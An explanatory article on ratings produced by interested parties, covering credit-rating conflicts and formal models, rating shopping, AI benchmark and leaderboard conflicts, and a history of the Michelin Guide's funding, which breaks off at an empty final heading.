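# Ratings built by parties with a stake in the rated activity

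## Kinds of stake a rater can have and two tests of credibility

A rating is a published grade or ranking that stands in for a judgement its readers cannot easily make themselves. Many influential ratings come from someone with an interest in the result. Bond issuers pay the agencies that grade their bonds, appliance makers declare the energy class of their own products, and AI developers publish test results for their own models. EHL Hospitality Insights' *What is the Michelin guide?* (2017) recounts that Michelin, a tyre company, began its guide in 1900 to get French motorists to drive more and wear out their tyres. These are *interested-party ratings*, in which the rater gains or loses from the grade itself or from the activity it covers. The firm, product or model that receives the grade is the *rated party*, and whatever the rater stands to gain or lose is its *stake*. A stake is a reason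 to ask in which direction the rater might be biased and whether anyone has checked the grade, but it does not show that the grade is wrong.

### Why raters are so often involved in what they rate

Buyers turn to ratings when they cannot judge quality for themselves. They can judge some products only after paying, and others, which economists call credence goods, not even then. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economics of ratings, gives the examples of a car owner whose brakes wear out early and a hospital patient who does badly, neither of whom can easily tell whether the seller was at fault. Experience is little help with things people seldom buy, such as open heart surgery, and warranties tend to cover outright failure rather than smaller differences in quality. A rater can do better because it may know more than the buyer and can pool the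 experience of many buyers. AI models raise the same difficulty, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) treats test scores as proxies for capabilities that users cannot assess directly.

A rater has to pay for the checking, get access to the product and the data, and know what to look for. The people who can do this are often already in the trade. The Chicago Board of Trade set up a grading system for wheat in 1848. In 1894 the National Board of Fire Underwriters, a body of insurers, established a bureau that tested electrical fittings for a fee. Access matters as much as money. Dranove and Jin point out that Leapfrog, which rates hospitals, has to get its data from the hospitals, whereas a magazine can rank universities from public figures without anyone's permission.

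Access is the main obstacle in AI too. According to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, the entities under evaluation, or institutions in a few well-resourced countries, largely control the computing power, model access, test data and funding that evaluators need. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, adds that evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Many of the experts also hold equity in the companies, and excluding them all could leave too few people able to do the work.

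### Six kinds of stake

In the simplest case, the rater is also the rated party. US carmakers, for example, measure the fuel economy of their own cars and report the figures to the Environmental Protection Agency. A grade that a firm gives its own product under a stated test method is a *self-declaration*. In AI, it usually appears in a *system card* (or model card), a developer's report on its own tests of a model, published at release. Developers may also bring in outside testers, but *Frontier AI Auditing* found that system cards sometimes mention them only in general terms, and sometimes developers do not name them at all.

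The rated party can also pay someone else to do the rating. Under the *issuer-pays* arrangement, the seller of a bond chooses the rating agency and pays its fee. Something similar can happen with a *benchmark* for AI models, which *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) defines as one or more datasets paired with a metric. The research group Epoch AI built FrontierMath as a hidden benchmark, meaning that its problems are not public. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) recounts that OpenAI funded its creation and that Epoch AI disclosed this after OpenAI had announced its own score on it. Other benchmarks belong to other kinds among the six, depending on who builds them and who pays. A developer that helps design a benchmark can get a good score without falsifying it, by testing what its models do well and leaving out what they do badly. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that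 the temptation to do this grows as scores come to affect market access, regulation or reputation.

A rater may take no fee for the rating and still sell the rated party something else. Arthur Andersen audited companies' accounts and also sold consulting services. After the collapse of its client Enron, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) barred accounting firms from doing both for the same client. A similar case in AI is Scale AI, which runs *leaderboards* (public rankings of models by benchmark score or, as on the Arena site, by users' votes) and also sells training data. Bansal and Maini (2025) noted in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that its customers included OpenAI and Cohere, which both develop the kind of model it ranks.

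A fourth kind of stake is ownership. The rater may own part of the rated party, or the reverse. A credit analyst who owns shares in the company whose bonds she grades has such a stake, as does an AI safety expert who grades a developer while holding its equity.

Michelin had a different kind of stake. It sold tyres, so it gained when people drove, whichever restaurant they drove to. A rater in this position profits from the activity as a whole. A firm that tests AI models for a living would be in much the same position if it earned little of its income from any single developer.

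Finally, the rater can be a rival or a critic. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are competitors, have tested the safety of each other's systems. Critics produce some *safety indices*, which are sets of grades for AI companies' safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, also launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in early 2026. A panel of seven outside experts assigns the grades, using evidence the institute has assembled. Some of that evidence comes from model cards, so the index relies partly on the developers' ratings of themselves.

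These kinds overlap. A drug maker that funds a trial of its own product against a competitor's is rating both itself and a rival. Official lists of conflicts also use different categories. The SEC's rule for credit rating agencies, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), lists payment by issuers, sales of other services to them, ownership of their securities and close business ties. Agencies may have most of these conflicts if they disclose them and have procedures to manage them. The conflicts that the SEC forbids outright include direct ownership in the rated party and a rating requested by a client who supplied 10% or more of the agency's net revenue in the last financial year. The rule doesn't separately list rivalry or a stake in the activity as a whole, though a catch-all clause covers any other material conflict that the agency identifies.

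A rating agency whose income comes from issuers' fees can still count as a "third-party" assessor under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary of testing and certification. In that vocabulary, a first-party assessor provides the thing under assessment or is itself that thing, and investors in it also count as first parties. A second-party assessor has a user's interest, as consumer advocates do. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest. Independence here means freedom from another's control, and the definition contains no condition about who pays. The vocabulary uses a separate term, impartiality, for objectivity about the result.

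### Which way the stake pulls

Knowing that a rater has a stake is only half of what a reader needs. The other half is which grades it rewards.

| Stake | Example | Grades it tends to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rater is the rated party | Carmaker's fuel economy figures; system card | High |
| Rated party pays the rater | Issuer-pays bond rating; FrontierMath | High, above all if the payer can go elsewhere |
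| Rater sells the rated party other services | Auditor that also consults; Scale AI's leaderboards | High for customers |
| Rater owns part of the rated party, or the reverse | Analyst with shares in a bond issuer | High for the firm in common ownership |
| Rater profits from the activity as a whole | Michelin guide | Whatever keeps people taking part; no favourite among the rated |
| Rater is a rival or critic | OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other; AI Safety Index | Low for the competitor, or for the practice under criticism |

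Car emissions tests are a clear example of the pull towards high grades. Dranove and Jin cite evidence that a US smog-check inspector may pass a car that should fail, because a reputation for easy passes attracts more customers. Reputation, usually seen as the remedy for bad raters, makes the problem worse here because the driver who chooses the inspector wants a pass and cares little whether the result is accurate.

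Fire insurers have nearly the opposite incentive. An insurer that approves a dangerous fitting may later have to pay for the fire, so it wants to know which fittings are dangerous. *Investor-pays* ratings, which their users pay for, create a similar incentive up to a point. But the SEC also lists subscribers' fees as a conflict when the subscribers may own investments that a rating could help or hurt. A subscriber who already owns a bond has a reason to dislike bad news about it. Many large institutions, for example, must sell a bond that falls below investment grade, the line that separates safer bonds from speculative ones. Forced sales are costly, and Dranove and Jin report an argument that such investors may prefer agencies to smooth their ratings over the business cycle.

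Theory also counts against the assumption that charging buyers instead of sellers must be an improvement. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, distinguish sellers, who use certification to signal quality, from buyers, who use it to inspect quality. In their analysis, certification at the seller's request makes the market more transparent because it is informative even when nobody uses it, while certification at the buyer's request gives the certifier a reason to limit transparency. This is not a defence of issuer-pays as such, because how much buyers learn is a separate matter from whether a paid certifier shades its grades. Even a rater with no tie to sellers can go wrong. A stock analyst, for example, may shade a forecast to protect a career.

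A rater with a stake in the activity as a whole is neutral only among the participants. Michelin had no reason to prefer one restaurant to another, but it might have gained by praising restaurants in general, if praise put more cars on the road. This neutrality protects the order of a ranking better than the level of its grades. When the rater is a critic, the worry is that the grades may be too low. In the July 2026 safety index, Anthropic came top with a C+ and three companies failed. Low grades like these could come from a harsh critic or from companies doing badly, and the grades alone are not enough to determine which.

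### Two tests of credibility

Two kinds of evidence can help show whether a rater is credible. The *outcome test* compares grades with what happens later. Highly rated bonds should default less often than poorly rated ones, and certified sellers should cheat less often than uncertified ones. TRUSTe, which certified websites as trustworthy, failed this test. Edelman's 2006 study, as Dranove and Jin report it, found that certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. Edelman attributed this to sites being certified without substantial verification. Dranove and Jin suggest that such results may also arise because firms that already have a good reputation don't bother to apply.

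An honest rater can do poorly on the outcome test. Many US schools have fewer than 100 pupils in a grade, and Kane and Staiger calculated in 2002 that the margin of error around a school's average score is as wide as the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of all schools. Large teaching hospitals take sicker patients, so their raw death rates make them look worse than they are. The test can also miss *rating inflation*, meaning grades higher than the rater's own evidence supports. If an agency raised every grade by one notch, its ranking would predict defaults exactly as well as before. People could detect the inflation only by comparing default rates at the same grade across years or agencies.

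For AI, Dave and colleagues express the idea as a formula. Their score–satisfaction gap is a benchmark's published score minus the satisfaction that the same provider delivers to users, with most weight on the users whose needs the benchmark matches best. A positive gap means the score overstates how well the provider satisfies those users. They computed the gap in a simulated market of six AI providers and 51 groups of consumers. Keeping benchmark questions private narrowed it on most benchmarks and widened it on a few. They set the users' needs and the benchmarks' weights themselves and present the results as hypotheses, so the definition is useful but the numbers are not findings about real benchmarks.

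The *stake test* is whether grades change when the stake changes and the rated thing does not. Drug trials suit this test because different funders often pay for trials of the same pair of drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares such trials for psychiatric drugs. ScienceBlog gives one example from Oostrom's data, the antidepressants Effexor and Prozac. Effexor came out ahead in 12 of the 14 trials that its maker, Wyeth, funded alone, and in one of three with other funding. All the trials were randomised and double-blind, and they measured the same standard outcomes.

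Three trials are very few. If funding made no difference, a random shuffle of those 17 results would still leave the other funders with one Effexor win or none about one time in eight. The whole collection, which covers trials from 1979 to 2015, is stronger evidence. A drug looked 49 percent more effective when its manufacturer or marketer was the sponsor than in trials with the same comparators and no such sponsor, according to Drug Discovery News. Oostrom found that observable differences between the trials did not explain the gap, but that publication bias was important, because unfavourable results were less likely to be published. This matters for ratings generally, because the published record can favour the sponsor even if every published trial is sound. Oostrom suggests that pre-registration, which means recording a trial before its results are known, may be an effective remedy.

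When rival companies sponsor trials, the results can be circular. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* reviews company-funded trials of antipsychotics and examines whether the sponsor explains the results. No single ranking of the three drugs can produce the pattern in the title, so something other than their overall quality must have affected the comparisons.

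Bansal and Maini tried a small version of the stake test on AI models. They imagined two companies that each sell training data and run a leaderboard, with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet standing in for the companies' experts. They trained one copy of a Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers to 10,000 instructions and another copy on Claude's. GPT-4o and Claude then each compared the two copies' replies to 805 queries. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred that copy 39.1% of the time. The two results differed by more than 11 percentage points even though both models judged the same two copies and the set-up assumed good faith and no leaked questions.

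It is hard to say how much of that is favouritism. GPT-4o showed almost no preference, so Claude may have been better at spotting a copy that really was superior. No money was involved, and Bansal and Maini say that they did not see the effect in Scale AI's actual rankings. In general, a stake test can show that two raters with different interests disagree about the same thing, but only an outcome can show which of them is nearer the truth.

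Neither test depends on how popular a rating is. People trusted the TRUSTe seal enough for websites to want it. *Intermediaries Revisited*, a study of certifiers, observes that even the most established have repeatedly been accused of laxity and self-dealing, and that the credit rating agencies failed to assess risk properly before the 2008 crisis. People can also largely ignore a sound rating. When New York began publishing report cards on heart surgery in 1990, highly ranked hospitals did not appear to gain much market share. Only hospitals whose rank differed from what people already believed saw a significant change. A record of accuracy doesn't guarantee that a rater will stay accurate, since some economic models predict that a rater that has earned trust with accurate grades will eventually exploit that trust.

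## Formal models of raters who are paid by those they rate

Rating agencies often answer the charge of bias by pointing to their reputation. Lo (2012), in *Reputation and Competition among Information Intermediaries*, cites a 2002 statement in which Standard & Poor's told the SEC that the ongoing value of its ratings business countered any short-run incentive to inflate. The argument comes down to one inequality. A rater gains by inflating a grade when

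f > qV

Here f is the extra fee that the inflated grade brings in, q is the chance that someone catches the rater, and V is the future profit the rater loses if caught. Suppose a small client's extra fee is $1 million and the future profit is $20 million. Inflating the grade is then profitable if the chance of exposure is below 5%. For a large client with an extra fee of $5 million, the threshold is 25%. A rater facing a 10% chance of exposure would therefore inflate the large client's grade but not the small client's.

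Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, derive this rule for an agency that sees an imperfect signal of whether an investment is good or bad. The issuer sees the proposed rating and pays only if it wants the rating published. Issuers never buy bad ratings, so the agency earns a fee only by giving a good one. In the model, good investments never default, bad ones sometimes do, and investors discover a lie only after a default. The chance of discovery, q, is therefore the chance that the agency's bad signal was right multiplied by the chance that a bad investment defaults. If these are 90% and 20%, q is 18%.

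Rare outcomes greatly weaken the discipline. If only one bad investment in 50 defaults, q cannot exceed 2%, and with $20 million at stake any fee above $400,000 makes inflation profitable. Delay also weakens it by reducing V. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a $20 million loss ten years away is equivalent to a $7.7 million loss today, which raises the threshold for a $1 million fee from 5% to 13%. The people who set the grade may also have left by then.

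In Elamin's model in *Believe Only What You See*, if nobody can ever verify a rating, there is no equilibrium in which the agency reveals what it knows. If there is any chance of verification, however small, a patient enough agency tells the truth. The inequality shows why, since no V is large enough when q is zero, but some V always is when q is positive. The patience required can be great, however. At q = 1%, the future profit has to be a hundred times the fee. Elamin uses the difference between no chance of verification and some chance to explain why agencies did their job in the ordinary bond market and failed in structured finance, where the securities are slices of large pools of loans.

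### Where the future profit comes from

V depends on the rater's prices, its competitors and the rest of its business. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) calculates V for a simple market. In each period a new producer sells one item, whose quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and buyers pay what they expect the item to be worth. A certifier can measure quality exactly, or it can take a bribe and certify the item as a 1. Buyers always discover a false certificate once they use the item and never trust that certifier again, so q is 100%.

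A certifier has a strong incentive to take bribes even if it is certain to be caught. If testing costs nothing, a monopoly certifier would charge 1/4, and half the producers would pay, giving it an average income of 1/8 per period. A producer with a poor item, who would otherwise sell it for 1/4, will pay a bribe of up to 3/4 for a perfect certificate. A bribe of that size equals six periods of honest income, so the certifier stays honest only if a dollar next period is worth at least 86 cents to it today. If two certifiers charged the same price and split the market evenly, the bribe would equal twelve periods of income for each, and the threshold would rise to 92 cents. Strausz concludes that honest certification is a natural monopoly, and that price competition tends to leave only one certifier in the market.

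He also finds that honesty can require a price above the one a monopolist would choose, because a higher price for honest certification lowers the largest bribe that producers will offer. In the example above, raising the price from 0.25 to its best level, 0.29, lowers the required patience only from 0.857 to 0.854.

The same model gives a reason to prefer an outside rater to self-declaration. An outside certifier can take only one producer's bribe at a time, but if buyers catch it, it also loses the fees of all the others. A producer who vouches for its own goods risks only its own future sales. With ten producers who take turns selling, each would have to value a dollar in the next period at 96 cents to stay honest, compared with 85 cents for an outside certifier charging its best price. The advantage assumes many clients of similar size. It shrinks when one client supplies much of the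 certifier's income, since that client's bribe can be large relative to the other income the certifier might lose.

Strausz concludes that if the prospect of future income keeps auditors honest, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 US law that separated auditing from consulting after Enron's collapse, may make them easier to corrupt by removing some of that income. This holds if an auditor would keep its consulting work after giving an unwelcome opinion and lose it only after a scandal. But a client can also use consulting contracts as the bribe, as Enron allegedly did. The consulting income then counts toward the bribe, f, as well as the value of future income, V, and the model alone does not determine which effect is larger.

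In Strausz's model, buyers trust a certifier until they catch it cheating. In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) instead model readers who don't know whether an agency is honest and never lies, or is an opportunist that lies when lying is profitable. The agency's reputation is the probability that readers assign to its being honest. An opportunist can grade accurately for years to build up its reputation, then exploit it by inflating ratings. Mathis and colleagues find that concern for reputation keeps an opportunist from lying only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. Once rating complex products becomes a major source of income, there is always some chance that the opportunist rates too leniently, and it is certain to inflate ratings when its reputation is good enough.

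So a long clean record can be a reason for more checking, since an opportunistic rater with such a record can profit most from abusing the trust it has earned. Mathis and colleagues support this by showing that the share of subprime mortgage securities with the top grade, AAA, rose over the preceding eight years, other things being equal, as their model predicts. But issuers who had become better at picking a lenient agency could have produced the same trend.

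Lo extends the model to agencies that set their own fees, and includes no naive investors. A monopoly agency charges an issuer the full value of a good rating, which rises with investors' trust in the agency. When a second agency enters, the temptation to lie stays about the same, but competition cuts the profit from rating good issuers, which makes up most of an honest agency's expected future profit. In the inequality, V falls and f does not, so agencies lie more often.

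V also varies with the economy. In Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's model in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, V depends on fee income, default rates, expectations and the competition for analysts. Booms discourage accuracy, partly because there are many fees to earn and few defaults to expose a bad rating. Bolton and colleagues add that investors may check ratings less carefully in good times.

### Shopping among honest raters

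Ratings can be too high even if every rater is honest. *Rating shopping* means getting several assessments and publishing only the most favourable. A bond issuer can do this because it typically pays an agency only if the rating is published, and can go to another agency if it dislikes the first rating. Bolton and colleagues quote Brian Clarkson, a former president of Moody's, as acknowledging that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on". In Skreta and Veldkamp's (2009) model of the practice, as Bolton and colleagues summarise it, agencies report their information truthfully. Issuers still mislead naive investors with inflated ratings, and have more scope to do so when the information is noisier.

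The size of the gain can be calculated. Suppose an issuer collects N honest ratings of the same bond, each equal to the true value μ plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Although each rating is right on average, the highest of several is too high on average. The chance that all N ratings fall below μ + tσ is Φ(t)ᴺ, where Φ(t) is the chance that a single one does. This formula gives the distribution of the highest rating, whose mean is μ + 1.54σ when N = 10.

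For most N the exact value has no simple formula, so people often use the approximation μ + σ√(2 ln N). The chance that a single error exceeds t standard deviations is less than e^(−t²/2), so N ratings contain, on average, fewer than N × e^(−t²/2) errors of that size. Setting this bound equal to one and solving for t gives √(2 ln N). The bound overstates the number of large errors, so the approximation is always too high, and much too high for small N.

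| Number of ratings, N | Exact average gain | Gain by the approximation | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 1.18σ | 109% |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 1.79σ | 54% |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 2.15σ | 39% |
| 20 | 1.87σ | 2.45σ | 31% |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 3.03σ | 21% |

Most of the gain comes from the first few attempts. The gain is also proportional to σ, so shopping for ratings helps more when they are noisier. If the raters share methods or data, their errors are correlated, and only the part of the error that differs between raters helps the shopper.

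Collecting more ratings still helps if readers see them all. The average of ten honest ratings has a typical error of 0.32σ, about a third of the error in one. Readers who see only the best of the ten can be badly misled, though if they know there were ten, they can at least subtract the expected gain from picking the best.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI developer that privately tests several versions of a model on a leaderboard. Dave and colleagues note that Meta did this on Arena before releasing Llama 4. With model versions, though, part of the best one's lead may be real, because they can differ in quality.

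### Trusting readers and the number of raters

Bolton and colleagues model ratings shopping with dishonest raters and two kinds of investor. Sophisticated investors understand the agency's incentives and draw conclusions from missing ratings. Trusting investors take every published rating at face value, perhaps because they manage other people's money and their pay barely depends on the result. The more trusting investors there are, the more a good rating is worth to the issuer, so the agency can charge a higher fee f for one and has more incentive to inflate ratings.

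In the model, two agencies serve the market worse than one over a broad range of assumptions. A second agency adds information, but it also gives the issuer another chance at a good rating, and the harm from this shopping outweighs the benefit of the extra information. When Bolton and colleagues extend the model to two periods, so that the model itself determines the value of a reputation, the monopoly does better in every case. They cite evidence from Becker and Milbourn that corporate bond ratings deteriorated as a third agency, Fitch, became a stronger competitor.

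In the model of Bolton and colleagues, the damage comes from the issuer's freedom to choose which ratings investors see, which is a different mechanism from Lo's. Competition has no clear effect on lying in this model. A second good rating adds less than the first, so each of two agencies can charge less for inflating, but each also has less future business to lose.

Inflation and shopping need different remedies. If the issuer pays up front regardless of the rating, the agency no longer earns more by inflating it. New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three main agencies along these lines. In the model, upfront payment stops inflation, but issuers can still shop for ratings, so Bolton and colleagues add a rule that every rating an issuer requests must become public. They also warn that an agency that has already been paid may do less careful work, and suggest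 oversight of its methods. This danger exists in other trades too. In January 2002 the German government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle after a laboratory carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for BSE, or mad cow disease, and Strausz reports that most accounts blamed cost-cutting. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh (2013), in *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?*, center their model on this problem by assuming that nobody can observe the agency's effort.

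In the basic model of Wang and Xu's *Race to the Top* (2015), the issuer pays every agency a small fee for a provisional rating, then pays the agency with the highest rating a larger fee to publish it. Only the agency that publishes can lose reputation, in proportion to its error. A single agency reports truthfully, but when several compete, each has to give a higher rating than the others to win the publication fee, and those that lose suffer no damage to their reputation, however inflated their ratings. Inflation rises with the publication fee and with the number of agencies. The publication fee also sets the maximum inflation, because an agency that exaggerated any further would lose more in reputation than it earned in fees.

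Wang and Xu then let agencies publish *unsolicited ratings*, which appear whether or not the issuer selects them. Each agency is now certain to bear the loss from exaggerating, while its chance of winning the publication fee falls as competitors arrive. More agencies therefore mean less inflation, the reverse of the basic model, but inflation disappears only when a third party pays for the ratings instead of the issuer. The reversal depends on unsolicited ratings being common enough to matter, and Bolton and colleagues describe them as extremely rare in practice.

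### How much a rater chooses to reveal

A certifier can also serve its own interests by disclosing very little, without lying or letting anyone shop for ratings. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studies a certifier that commits in advance to a disclosure rule. He finds that, under a range of conditions, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard, and that it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

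Suppose products are worth between $0 and $100, with every value equally likely, and the certifier gives the same pass to every seller who pays. Buyers value a product with a pass at the average, $50, and assume that one without it is worthless. Every seller therefore pays almost $50 for the pass, including sellers of excellent products, who would prefer a more detailed certificate but cannot buy one. The certifier ends up with nearly all the money buyers spend, and buyers learn nothing about quality. Someone checking for inflated ratings would find none, because no grade is false.

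More recent work finds a weaker form of the result. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, assume that a seller's costs depend on the quality of the good. The profit-maximising scheme then leaves some sellers informed about the quality of their goods and others uninformed, and gives buyers only part of the information.

Vague grades give producers less reason to bribe a certifier. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013), which brings together Lizzeri's and Strausz's arguments, points out that a producer gains nothing by corrupting a certifier that reveals nothing. But producers also have no reason to invest in quality if the certificate never shows it. The paper finds that somewhat noisy disclosure can keep a certifier credible and, in some conditions, raise investment above its level under full disclosure.

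The payer can also affect what a rating measures. In *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026), investors pay for ratings that are as informative as possible about a firm's underlying value, because they want to trade on them. Firms pay for ratings that mix this information with signs of how hard their insiders are working, which strengthens the insiders' incentives through the share price. Two honest ratings of the same firm could therefore differ because they measure different things, and a stake test that compares them would have to allow for that before treating the gap as bias.

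### A simulated AI evaluator that depends on developers

Few of these models include the whole chain from a score to the funding and product decisions that follow. Dave and colleagues used their simulated AI market to try this for a captured evaluator, meaning one that depends for revenue on the companies it evaluates. They changed four things at once:

- Developers can submit several versions of a model in each round and keep the best score. Each extra submission costs them part of their research budget.
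- Developers who pay get early access to new benchmarks, which moves their beliefs about the hidden scoring weights 70% of the way towards the truth.
- Some developers receive an allowance from a parent company that they can spend on submissions.
- The evaluator becomes a company with its own budget, which it fills from submission fees and from investors.

They ran the market 30 times with actors that follow fixed rules and twice with language models making the strategic decisions, and compared each run with a matching market without the four changes. They measured concentration as the sum of the squares of the developers' market shares, which is 0.17 for six equal firms and 1 for a monopoly. Concentration rose by 0.041 on average under fixed rules but fell by 0.029 with language models. The gap between published scores and user satisfaction widened slightly in both language-model runs, by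 0.011 and 0.008.

Two runs are very little evidence. If the four changes had no effect, there would be a one in four chance that two independent runs would both show a wider gap, and the same chance that both would show a fall in concentration. The rise in the 30 rule-based runs is also weak evidence, since chance would produce a difference that large about one time in five. Dave and colleagues call the opposite signs suggestive and say that neither effect is established.

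The wider gap is also nearly built into the simulation, because extra submissions raise a developer's published score without improving its model, while satisfaction depends on the model's true abilities. Dave and colleagues model the gain from extra submissions with the √(2 ln N) formula, which overstates it by 39% at their limit of ten submissions. They also removed the usual three-round delay in reporting scores, to let the effect show as strongly as possible. A result they did not expect may be more interesting. Under fixed rules, the changes had seemed to favour developers who invest in safety, but in the language-model runs one developer, Apex, gained 8 percentage points of market share while its spending on safety fell. Dave and colleagues attribute this to Apex's ability to fill the extra leaderboard slots, but they made four changes together, so the runs cannot show which one was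 responsible.

### Conditions and magnitudes

The models reach different conclusions about whether more raters make ratings better, mostly because their assumptions differ. Lizzeri finds that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything, but he assumes they cannot lie. Lo assumes that agencies can lie and finds that competition removes their incentive to be honest. In Wang and Xu's model, the effect of more raters depends on whether a rated party can hide a bad result. Applying this work to a real rating therefore requires knowing, above all, whether the rater's pay depends on the grade, who decides what gets published, and how soon a wrong grade would be discovered.

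The models cannot show how large the bias is. Measuring it requires a stake test on real ratings. For example, with a fee of $1 million and $20 million at stake, an agency inflates if its chance of exposure is 4% and stays honest if it is 6%, but probably no one, including the agency, knows that chance so precisely. Bolton and colleagues take the cost of a lost reputation as given in their main model, and Wang and Xu measure inflation in units of reputation that have no market price.

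## Histories of the Michelin Guide and of ratings run by insurers and trade groups

The Michelin Guide's source of funding changed partway through its history, while its stars and most of its inspection rules stayed the same. This makes the guide useful for studying how a rater's stake affects its ratings, although restaurants are hard to check.

### A free guide for motorists

André and Édouard Michelin printed and gave away 35,000 copies of their first guide in 1900, when France had fewer than 3,000 cars. According to EHL Hospitality Insights, the book was mostly a technical manual, with road maps, instructions for changing a tyre and the addresses of petrol stations and Michelin dealers. Other guides of the time served rail travellers, and this one appealed partly because it covered places no train reached. Restaurants got their own entries only in later editions.

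In the 1920s the Michelin brothers began to charge for the guide, stopped accepting paid advertisements from hotels and recruited anonymous inspectors to visit restaurants. The guide awarded its first stars in 1926 and introduced the three levels in the early 1930s. Michelin still defines the stars in terms of a road trip: one star marks a restaurant worth a stop, two stars a detour and three a special journey. Michelin pays for its inspectors' meals. Inspectors and editors decide on stars in "star sessions", and if they disagree, someone visits the restaurant again.

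Michelin sold tyres, so it gained when people drove to a restaurant, whichever one they chose, and it had no reason to favour any of them. It also had some reason to be accurate, since a driver who crossed France for a bad dinner might not make such a trip again. But it had little reason to spend heavily on checking restaurants, because a cheaper guide that readers trusted just as much would have sold as many tyres.

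### The scandals of 2004 and 2005

Pascal Rémy, a Michelin inspector in France for 16 years, told the company in 2003 that he planned to publish a book about his work, and Michelin dismissed him that December. His book, *L'Inspecteur se met à table* ("The Inspector Sits Down at the Table"), came out in 2004. Michelin maintained that its inspectors visited all 4,000 restaurants in the French guide every 18 months, and the starred ones several times a year. Rémy wrote that the real interval was about three and a half years. He also wrote that France had 11 inspectors when he joined and five when he left, although Michelin had hinted that there were 50 or more. He alleged that Michelin treated famous chefs such as Paul Bocuse and Alain Ducasse as untouchable.

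Michelin denied the charges. Gastromondiale's *A Brief History of Guide Michelin’s Management*, a critic's hostile account, reports that Derek Brown, then director of the guides, said 70 inspectors moved around Europe as needed. Michelin responded to the charge of protecting famous chefs by saying that giving three stars to a restaurant that didn't deserve them made no sense, because customers would write in and complain. Rémy sued for unfair dismissal and lost.

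Arithmetic gives a partial check on the two accounts. An inspector eats about 250 restaurant meals a year, according to EHL Hospitality Insights. Five inspectors would eat 1,250, enough to visit each of 4,000 restaurants once every 3.2 years, which is close to what Rémy said. Eleven inspectors could barely complete an 18-month cycle, and only if they made no repeat visits and tried no new restaurants. Rémy's figures are therefore consistent with one another. Brown's 70 inspectors could have kept the promise if enough of them ate in France, but Michelin did not say how many did.

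The second scandal concerned Michelin's 2005 guide to Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, which recommended Ostend Queen, a restaurant in the Belgian port of Ostend, for good food at a moderate price. The restaurant had not yet opened when the guide went to press. Michelin admitted the mistake and withdrew the edition, some 50,000 copies. The entry proves that a recommendation could reach print without a proper visit, but a single case can't show how many others did.

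The main complaint in both affairs was about too little work, not about who funded the guide. Cost-cutting caused the same fault in Germany's BSE laboratories. A neutral stake does much less to prevent laziness than to prevent favouritism.

### From the tyre budget to tourism boards

The guide was also losing more than $24 million a year, according to a 2011 Financial Times report cited in Houck's *The High Price of a Michelin Guide*. Michelin's sales were then about $8 billion a quarter, so the losses were less than a tenth of one percent of its revenue. The company could have covered them, but it cut staff and looked for new income from online reservations, events, corporate sponsors and governments that wanted tourists.

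| Payer | Start | Reported sum |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 2015 | About $1.8 million over five years |
| Thailand | 2017 | About $4.4 million over five years |
| California | 2019 | $600,000 |
| Florida and three of its cities | 2022 | About $1.5 million over three years |
| Texas and five of its cities | 2024 | $2.7 million over three years |
| Six Southern US states | 2025 | $4.95 million over three years |

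The South Korean and Thai sums come from Houck. In the United States, Michelin had covered New York, Chicago, Washington and the San Francisco Bay Area for years without tourism money, according to the Miami Herald's *Here is how much Florida says it paid to bring Michelin*. California then paid for an expansion to the rest of the state.

Florida's tourism agency first announced a cost of $150,000 for the Michelin Guide. A few days later, the Miami Herald's *It’ll cost way more than $150,000 to bring Michelin Guide to Florida* put the likely total at $1,494,000, because the state would pay $150,000 every year and agencies in Miami, Orlando and Tampa would each add about $116,000 a year. KERA News' *Texas bets $2.7 million that Michelin Guide will provide tourism boost* (2024) lists annual payments of $450,000 from the state and $90,000 from each of five cities.

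Michelin executives discussed these contracts at an event in Paris in October 2025. *Michelin wants us to trust its hotel ratings, but should we?*, a Bloomberg report in The Star, says this was the first time the company had spoken explicitly about them. Julianna Twiggs, Michelin's head of international business development, said the company needs such partners "because what we do is costly". The executives named Thailand as the first partner and Saudi Arabia as a current one. They would not give the number of inspectors or details of the guide's profitability.

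Neither claim to be first fits easily with the earlier record. South Korea's tourism organisation made its initial payment in 2015, two years before the first Bangkok guide. Claire Dorland Clauzel, then the executive in charge of the guides, told the Washington Post in 2017 that some governments sponsor a guide to attract tourists. She also said that the Hong Kong Tourism Board had funded the Hong Kong guide, but after the board denied it, she named corporate sponsors instead.

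### What the money buys

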